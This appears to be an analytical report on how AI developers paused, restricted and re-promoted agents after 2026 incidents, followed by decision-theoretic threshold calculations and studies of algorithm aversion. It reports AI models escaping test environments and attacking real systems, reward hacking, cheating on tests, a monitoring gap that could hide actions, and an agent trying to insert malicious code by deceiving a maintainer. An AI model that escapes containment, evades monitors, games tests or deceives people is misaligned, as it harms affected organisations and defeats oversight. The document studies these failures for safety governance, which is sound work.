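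One of the misses that OpenAI labeled low-severity was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on a machine, but it timed out. The label is fair if OpenAI chose it because little was at stake on that machine, but if OpenAI chose it because the command failed, the label mostly reflects good luck.

### OpenAI's training pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately halted research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with internet access. The company then examined each type of work separately and let some resume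 under new controls.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to gather evidence that the models behaved as intended. This came closest to requiring a good record, but OpenAI didn't say how much evidence would be enough. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

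That summer, OpenAI restricted one model because it was uncertain what the model could do, not because of an incident. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that test results meant the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, although Astra had no part in the July break-in.

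Reports differ on what triggered OpenAI's September training pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says that OpenAI's incident report linked the pause to a research model's escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September. It also says that the mechanism for stopping the model failed. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, training resumed on 1 October after 11 days. The pause therefore began on 20 September, the day of the escape, which supports the second account.

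OpenAI had said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and blocked the models from internet access before restarting training.

METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one weakness to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

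OpenAI has since changed how it handles unclear evidence. Under its August monitoring rules, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. By November it had also installed a central stop system that halts a model within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, as described in The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Any research job in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case. If the stop system fails, frontier research models can't run until it is working again.

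### A release that OpenAI shelved

GPT-6.1 Astra missed its planned October release, although it had caused no public incident. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a report that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in November that it had postponed the model to have more time to meet its safety criteria.

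On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use. Releasing a newer version can be a sensible way to return to the market, but that version needs its own evidence. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show that GPT-6.1 Astra ever met the criteria.

### Anthropic's evaluations and training environments

Anthropic reported on 30 July that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. These happened during outside cybersecurity evaluations, when somebody had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Days later the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported another incident from its own testing. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

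Before resuming its own evaluations, Anthropic added a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. It also moved high-risk evaluations to more isolated environments. Outside testers must now check the isolation before each evaluation and confirm that the task can be solved. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed manual review and others needed an updated monitor. Utah handles Doctronic similarly, in that a doubt about one drug doesn't suspend all the others.

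Two earlier decisions had different triggers. In February Anthropic saw signs that a model in training was reward hacking, or earning rewards without doing the task as intended. It discarded three days of training and resumed from a version saved before the behaviour appeared. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing new ones faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and reinstated each one only after it was fixed.

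Anthropic also found that some human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. A rule that withdraws an environment after one warning gives little protection if reviewers can easily dismiss the warning.

### When new safeguards are a sound basis for return

Requiring a certain number of successes would have been a poor way to end most of these pauses. A halted training run produces no trials, so it can't build a good record the way a factory supplier can under tightened inspection. For a failure as severe as an escape, the requirement could also be tens of thousands of trials without a failure. Cutting the models off from the internet, by contrast, reduces the risk immediately.

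This approach is soundest when the company understands the cause and can remove it. Anthropic has some evidence that one cause is training in environments where cheating is possible. It deliberately trained a model on 80 such environments, then put it through simulated incidents like those of the summer. The model broke out of its simulated environment and attacked other simulated systems. The same model before that training, and several publicly available Claude models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

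The experiment supports repairing flawed training environments before models use them again. But it doesn't show that the production models are safe, because Claude models had attacked real systems despite Anthropic's efforts to remove such environments. Anthropic thinks cheating in training only partly explains the attacks.

If the cause is uncertain, a safeguard should work whatever the model tries to do. OpenAI's ban on internet access nearly meets this standard if the isolation holds. The company's August rules had already called for stronger network isolation, yet a model reached the internet 23 days after the largest training run restarted. According to The Insider, a monitor detected the escape, so a second safeguard worked when the first failed. This is a good reason to have several safeguards, but it also shows that they needed testing, however confident OpenAI was in August.

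Break-out tests reveal weaknesses in a safeguard, but they don't show how many remain after those are repaired. Two teams working separately could provide a rough estimate. Suppose one team finds ten weaknesses and another finds eight, including four of the first team's ten. If the second team found the same share of all weaknesses, 40%, there are about 20 in total, and about six are still undiscovered. The true total is probably higher, since both teams are likely to find the easiest ones.

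Adding safeguards before returning an agent to service also doesn't measure how the agent itself behaves. A company may know that it has closed the route used in an incident but not how often its models still look for another. None of these decisions came with a success rate that outsiders could check, unlike the published promotion schemes for software agents. Companies could report how many runs they monitored after an agent's return, how many unauthorized attempts they detected, and how many known test attempts their monitors missed.

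### Counting cheating as success or failure

Even a company that published its agents' success rate would have to decide how to count misconduct. METR (2026) faced this problem when it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated by exploiting faults in the tests or using forbidden methods, and METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

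| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It usually counts cheating as failure, which puts Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

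A smaller example shows why one score isn't enough for a promotion. Suppose an agent completes 70 of 100 tasks honestly, fails 20 and cheats on 10. Its pass rate is 70% if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, 80% if cheating counts as success, and 78% if the operator discards those tasks. An agent that completes 70 tasks honestly and fails the other 30 also scores 70% under METR's rule, but it would be much safer to leave unsupervised.

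An operator should therefore count cheating as failure when measuring useful work, and record it separately as misconduct. When deciding how strong containment must be, the operator should also consider what the agent achieved by cheating, because a forbidden method can reveal an ability that the ordinary score does not reflect.

METR warns that if future models show far fewer undesirable tendencies, such as cheating, they may have learned to avoid detection. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 60% chance that a model behaves well, a 35% chance that it misbehaves openly and a 5% chance that it misbehaves but hides it. A long clean record rules out open misbehaviour, which raises the chance of hidden misbehaviour to 5/65, or about 8%. More clean trials of the same kind won't reduce it. Testing for hidden misbehaviour requires deep access to the company's internal systems, which METR says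 an ordinary pre-release evaluation doesn't provide.

METR's access was limited. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says that it didn't change any conclusions as a result, but that the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Ten runs out of 122

AISI's *Incident Report* describes how researchers ran seven models on a cybersecurity challenge a total of 122 times. The models had internet access, and the developers' cyber safeguards were turned off. In ten of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to place malicious code in a public software project and deceive its maintainer into accepting it. A person caught the attempt, and AISI found no resulting harm.

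AISI stopped all related evaluations within an hour of declaring the incident. Its staff had found the conduct in one run by then, and a later review raised the count to ten. Waiting for a precise rate would have been a mistake, because one severe failure in so few runs is already strong evidence that the rate exceeds any strict limit.

The ten runs amount to 8.2% of the total, with an exact two-sided 95% interval of about 4% to 15%. But that average combines very different models:

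| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% to 8% |

The 19 separate actions that AISI counted would be a worse basis for a rate, because most came from one sustained effort by one agent. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used. If every three runs therefore counted as one independent run, the record would be more like 3 cases in 41, with an interval of 1.5% to 20%. The tasks varied too, because in some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without leaving the intended scope.

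### What tests without safeguards show about deployment

AISI's 8% isn't an estimate of how often a released model would do the same, because customers use models with safeguards in place and few give them a nearly impossible hacking task with open internet access. The result does show that some models can behave this way without being told to deceive anyone, so using them safely depends partly on safeguards outside the model.

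To estimate the rate in deployment, an operator would need at least two more figures. Suppose a model attempts a serious unauthorized action in 10% of very hard tasks, safeguards stop 99% of the attempts, and 1% of its work consists of such tasks. An attempt would then succeed about once in 100,000 tasks. Showing that the safeguards stop 99% of attempts would take 299 attempts with no misses, or about 3,000 very hard tasks. The test would still overstate how well the safeguards work if the model was better at hiding its attempts in real use.

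Tests without safeguards are better suited to comparing models. OpenAI built such tests from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. If Astra shared Sol's rate, it would have less than a 4% chance of completing four independent tests without an attempt, so a few tests are enough to show an improvement. Showing that Astra's rate under those conditions was below 1% would again take about 300 tests without an attempt. In September OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to acknowledge that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

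AISI's tests are closer to real use for agents inside AI companies. Evaluators turn safeguards off to measure what a model can do, and until August OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every training or evaluation run that used tools. The results are therefore more useful for deciding how much freedom to give an agent in a laboratory than for predicting how a released product will behave.

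## Whether costs justify two thresholds or one

OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their agents after one or a few incidents, but neither published how much harm it thought would come from wrongly trusting an agent or wrongly restricting one. An operator who quantifies both harms can work out how much evidence to require, and the estimates also help show whether promotion and demotion need separate thresholds.

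### One threshold for both decisions

Let p be the probability, given everything the operator knows, that a system meets its requirement. Let H be the cost of letting an unfit system work without review until the next decision, and D the cost of keeping a fit system under review for the same period. Granting autonomy is a mistake only if the system is unfit, so its expected cost is (1 − p)·H. Withholding autonomy has an expected cost of p·D. Autonomy is the cheaper choice when

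(1 − p)·H < p·D, which gives p > H / (H + D).

Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. If a false promotion is 20 times as bad as needless review, the threshold is 20/21, or 95.2%.

The formula doesn't include the system's current status, so an operator who follows it promotes a system when p rises above 95.2% and demotes it when p falls below the same figure.

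Even so, the rule can look very lopsided in practice. Take a requirement of at most 2% failures and a uniform prior. After n trials without a failure,

p = 1 − 0.98ⁿ⁺¹,

which first passes 95.2% at 150 trials. If the system fails on the next trial, p drops to 81% and the system loses its autonomy. With one failure in N trials,

p = 1 − 0.98ᴺ⁺¹ − (N + 1) × 0.02 × 0.98ᴺ,

and this passes the threshold again at 238 trials. The system therefore needs 150 successes to earn autonomy, loses it after one failure, and needs 87 more successes to regain it, all under a single threshold.

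A system can lose its autonomy after a single failure only soon after promotion. If it had completed 237 trials before its first failure, it would have kept its autonomy.

The next table varies the cost ratio. In every row, a failure on the first trial after promotion costs the system its autonomy.

| H ÷ D | Threshold | Clean trials to earn autonomy | Further successes to regain it |
|---|---|---|---|
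| 1 | 50% | 34 | 48 |
| 5 | 83.3% | 88 | 71 |
| 20 | 95.2% | 150 | 87 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 228 | 100 |

One failure is enough for demotion even when the two mistakes cost the same. Costs mainly determine how long the first promotion takes, while demotion is sudden because a failure is stronger evidence than a success.

The prior also affects how many successes a system needs for promotion. A uniform prior gives a new system only a 2% chance of meeting a 2% limit on its failure rate. An operator who starts with roughly even odds, by crediting the system with 34 clean trials, would promote it after 116 more. One failure would still demote it, and it would then need 87 successes to return. An operator who instead considered only two failure rates possible, 1% and 5%, and thought them equally likely, would promote the system after 73 successes, demote it after one failure, and promote it again after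 39 more successes.

### Which reasons create a real gap

Under a single threshold, two systems with the same p get the same treatment, even if one already works alone and the other doesn't. Treating them differently makes sense only if the cost of a decision depends on the system's current status. Four common arguments for separate thresholds differ in how well they meet this condition. The irreversibility argument has two rows because it covers two situations.

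| Reason | Threshold for promotion | Threshold for demotion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing level has a cost | Rises | Falls | A real gap |
| Review falls after promotion | Rises | Rises equally | A higher single threshold |
| Harm is irreversible | Rises | Rises equally | A higher single threshold |
| Promotion is hard to undo | Rises | Falls | A real gap |
| The developer selects the record | Unchanged | Unchanged | Good results count for less |

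**Switching costs.** Staff may have to be retrained or software reconfigured whenever a system changes level. If each change costs S, promotion pays only when p exceeds (H + S)/(H + D), and demotion pays only when p falls below (H − S)/(H + D). With H at 20 times D and S at half of D, the thresholds are 97.6% and 92.9%. (This compares costs over one period and ignores the chance of switching back later.)

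The system in the example would then need 185 clean trials for promotion instead of 150. A first failure would demote it only if it came within the next 27 trials, compared with 87 under the single threshold. Switching costs therefore justify hysteresis like that in AWS's tiers, but because they make demotion harder, they can't justify a rule that makes it easier than the single threshold does.

Full review of a system produces more evidence than the sampling that follows promotion. The extra evidence has some value, V, because it improves later decisions. Counting V as a benefit of full review changes the threshold to (H + V)/(H + D). If V is a fifth of D, the threshold is 96.2%, and the first promotion takes 161 clean trials.

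The same 96.2% threshold applies to demotion, since restoring review also restores the evidence. A higher single threshold makes promotion harder and demotion easier, which is what many people want when they ask for two thresholds.

p can also fall without any failure when there is little new evidence. Suppose p is 97% at promotion, and each month there is a 1% chance that an unnoticed change makes a fit system unfit. With no new evidence, p falls below 95.2% after two months, and the operator should check the system again or restore review.

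Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with experimentation*, study a similar problem in economics. In their model, costly trials come before adoption, learning can continue afterwards at a different pace, and enough bad news leads to withdrawal. They conclude that regulators who require authorization should grant it leniently. That seems reasonable for a product whose faults soon show in use, but it is poor advice for an agent whose errors nobody will notice once review stops.

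A middle level of autonomy does produce two thresholds, because it takes two to separate three actions. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980), a doctor withholds treatment when disease is unlikely, treats without testing when it is very likely, and orders a further test in between. Neither threshold depends on what the doctor did before.

An operator could similarly let an agent handle only small refunds. Suppose this middle level provides four fifths of the benefit of full autonomy but prevents nine tenths of the harm from an unfit agent. With H still at 20 times D, the agent should enter the middle level when p reaches 71%, after 62 clean trials, and full autonomy when p reaches 98.9%, after 223. A failure on the 224th trial would lower p to 94%, so the agent would return to small refunds instead of full review. The middle level therefore makes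 demotion less severe without a special rule.

An operator can make up for a delayed promotion later but can't bring back a person the system killed, which is a good reason to set H high. If H rises from 20 to 100 times D, the first climb lengthens from 150 to 228 trials. But leaving an unfit system in service risks the same deaths as promoting it, so the higher H applies to both promotion and demotion.

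A promotion that is hard to undo creates a real gap between the two thresholds. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) analyses activities whose effects appear only once they are under way, when undoing them is costly. It works out when a regulator should commit in advance not to reconsider an approval.

A company that dismisses its reviewers after promoting an agent makes demotion expensive, because it would have to rehire them. If rehiring costs five times D, demotion is worthwhile only when p falls below 71%. The system with 150 clean trials and one failure has a p of 81%, so it would stay in service, although the company would never promote a new system with that record. A second failure on the next trial would lower p to 59% and justify demotion. A company that plans to dismiss its reviewers should ask for more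 evidence before promoting an agent, but it would do better to keep enough of them to make demotion cheap.

A developer who wants a promotion may run several batches of trials and submit only the best. A system that fails 5% of the time has a 4.8% chance of completing 59 trials without a failure. If the developer runs ten such batches, the chance that at least one has no failures is 39%. The operator should therefore give less weight to good results that the developer selected, whether they support a promotion or a return after an incident. Failures that the developer admits don't need this adjustment.

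The threshold for p stays the same, but reaching it takes more reported successes. Registering every batch before it starts, or having someone else choose the trials, addresses the problem more directly than a second threshold would. A fine would punish concealment without withdrawing a useful system, so an operator who wants to punish it would not need harsh demotions.

### Expected harm or an absolute rule

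The calculations so far treat all failures as alike and all unfit systems as equally harmful. An expected-harm rule instead multiplies the rate of each kind of failure by the damage it does, then compares the total with the cost of review.

Suppose an agent makes an ordinary error, costing $50, in 2% of tasks and a severe error, costing $100,000, in about 1 in 10,000. The expected harm per task is $1 from ordinary errors plus $10 from severe ones, or $11. If review costs $15 a task, the agent should work alone, even if review would prevent all of the harm.

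Suppose the estimate for severe errors carries as much weight as a record of one severe error in 10,000 tasks, and the agent makes another in its next 500. The estimate becomes two in 10,500, and expected harm rises to about $20 a task. The operator should restore review, and the agent would need about 3,800 more tasks without a severe error to justify removing it again. If review cost $25 a task, the agent should keep working alone despite the severe error.

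Many people would find that last result unacceptable, and some would prefer an absolute rule that demotes a system after any severe failure. The best argument against such a rule is that it ignores what replaces the system. A fleet of driverless cars that killed people half as often as human drivers would still kill someone about every 180 million miles. Withdrawing it permanently after the first death would return those miles to human drivers and double the death rate. An absolute rule also gives companies a reason to describe severe failures as minor.

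Defenders of a fixed rule can answer that an expected-harm calculation needs figures that operators rarely have, such as the rate of severe failures to within a factor of ten. If severe failures should almost never happen, a single one probably means the design is flawed, as in the reactor example. The people estimating the harm may also want to keep the system running. A fixed rule takes effect before they can argue about it, which matters when an agent is attacking somebody's computers.

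The choice between the two rules should depend on how often sound systems fail severely. If a sound system fails severely once in a million tasks and handles 1,000 tasks a day, an absolute rule will demote it needlessly about once in 1,000 days. If it fails severely once in 2,000 tasks, the rule will demote it about every two days, and the operator will learn almost nothing from the demotions.

For rare severe failures, the operator can combine the rules by always pausing the affected function, then using expected harm to decide whether to restore it. A short, narrow pause causes little disruption. Investigating the failure can also replace the guessed failure rate with evidence about the cause, which the simple update from one failure to two leaves out.

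### Whether fast demotion reflects dread

Critics could object that these calculations rationalize what people do out of fear. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that powerful technological and social changes systematically destroy public trust in the people who manage risks. A related idea, called the asymmetry principle, is that bad news lowers trust much more than good news raises it. If operators and regulators react this way, they will demote systems too quickly regardless of the evidence.

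Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, tested the principle in two surveys and found evidence that people's responses to news depend on their initial trust as well as the type of news. Two regulators could therefore respond differently to the same failure if one already distrusted the company.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on how people react to a machine's errors. Across five studies, 2,367 participants chose whether a statistical model or a human forecaster would determine their bonus. In the largest study, with 1,036 people recruited online, the task was to rank American states by number of departing airline passengers. Some participants first saw ten of the model's forecasts with the correct answers, some made ten forecasts of their own, some did both and some did neither. All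 of them then chose between the model's forecast and their own for one paid round.

The model was wrong by an average of 4.3 places and the participants by 8.3. *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the data, gives the choices in each group:

| What participants saw first | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| Neither | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own forecasts | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's forecasts | 111 of 253 (44%) |
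| Both | 106 of 255 (42%) |

Seeing the model's errors lowered the share of participants who chose it from 57% to 43%, while seeing their own errors had no significant effect on their choices. The result also appeared when participants chose between the model and a stranger, so pride in their own forecasts doesn't fully explain it. Across the five studies, 83% of participants who saw both forecasters perform saw the model do better.

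Part of the lost confidence, however, was a sensible correction. Participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and those who had seen its forecasts expected about 15. It ranked six correctly. In the first study, which used business school applicants, seeing the model's forecasts lowered the share of predictions that participants expected to be close from 47% to 28%. The true share was about 18%, judging by the bonuses the model would have earned.

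Dietvorst and colleagues do have evidence that people abandon a machine too readily, because the correction doesn't explain all of their results. In the airline study, participants who had seen the model estimated its average error at about six places, which was less accurate than the estimate of five from those who had seen nothing. The participants who had seen the model also expected it to get more states exactly right than they would themselves, yet most bet on themselves.

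That evidence applies only partly to demotion. A participant who rejected the model had to rely on a forecaster whose error was nearly twice as large, whereas an operator who demotes an agent usually keeps using it with a person checking its work. According to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, some researchers speak of algorithm aversion only when the algorithm is recognizably the better option. A short record seldom shows that using a system without review is the better option. In the 150-trial example, an operator who felt no dread would still demote the system after one failure.

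Later findings also differ on how strongly people react to errors. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, gave 87 people ten rounds of flood forecasting with advice from either an algorithm or an expert. Both sources gave the same advice, which was badly wrong in the first round. The researchers didn't find that people reduced their use of the algorithm's advice more than the expert's after the error, and use of the algorithm's advice then rose more. The sample was small, so the study could have missed a modest aversion to the algorithm.

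In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams and then bid for the chance to use it, with a 50-cent reward for each success. They bid 27 cents on average after seeing one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. If they had taken the observed success rates at face value and ignored risk, they would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. They trusted the tool too little after one error, but each further error lowered their bids less than it would have under this calculation.

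People may trust a system far too much when they can't see its errors. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently accurate assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the wrong one 48% of the time. For an agent that works with little review, excessive trust seems a greater danger than dread.

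Averages across studies hide large differences between settings. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a review of 163 studies, finds that people prefer AI when they think it more capable than humans and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. Otherwise they tend to prefer humans. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as an example of a task where people favor AI, and medical diagnosis as one where they favor humans. After equally serious errors, a regulator of prescription software may therefore face more pressure to demote a system than a factory manager would.

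People also differ in how they judge algorithms. *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence* reports that roughly equal numbers of people lean toward and against algorithms, and that those with a lower opinion of an algorithm gave its errors more weight. If a company leaves demotion to whoever is on duty, the result may depend on that person's temperament. Writing down H, D and the prior before the first failure would reduce this problem and let others check whether a demotion followed from them.

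Some of the aversion may come from a belief that algorithms can't learn from mistakes. In seven studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people avoid algorithms that err because they hold this belief, often wrongly. The belief may well be right about an agent whose developers haven't changed it since the failure, and the same conditions could produce the same error again. Restoring review until someone has fixed the fault is then reasonable. Once a repair has passed its tests, continued refusal to promote the agent needs another justification.

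The arithmetic can help distinguish justified caution from dread. If the system in the first example had completed 500 trials without a failure, one ordinary failure would still leave p above 99.9%, far above the 95.2% threshold. To justify demoting it then, an operator would need a reason beyond the count of successes and failures, such as a severe failure or signs that the system had changed.
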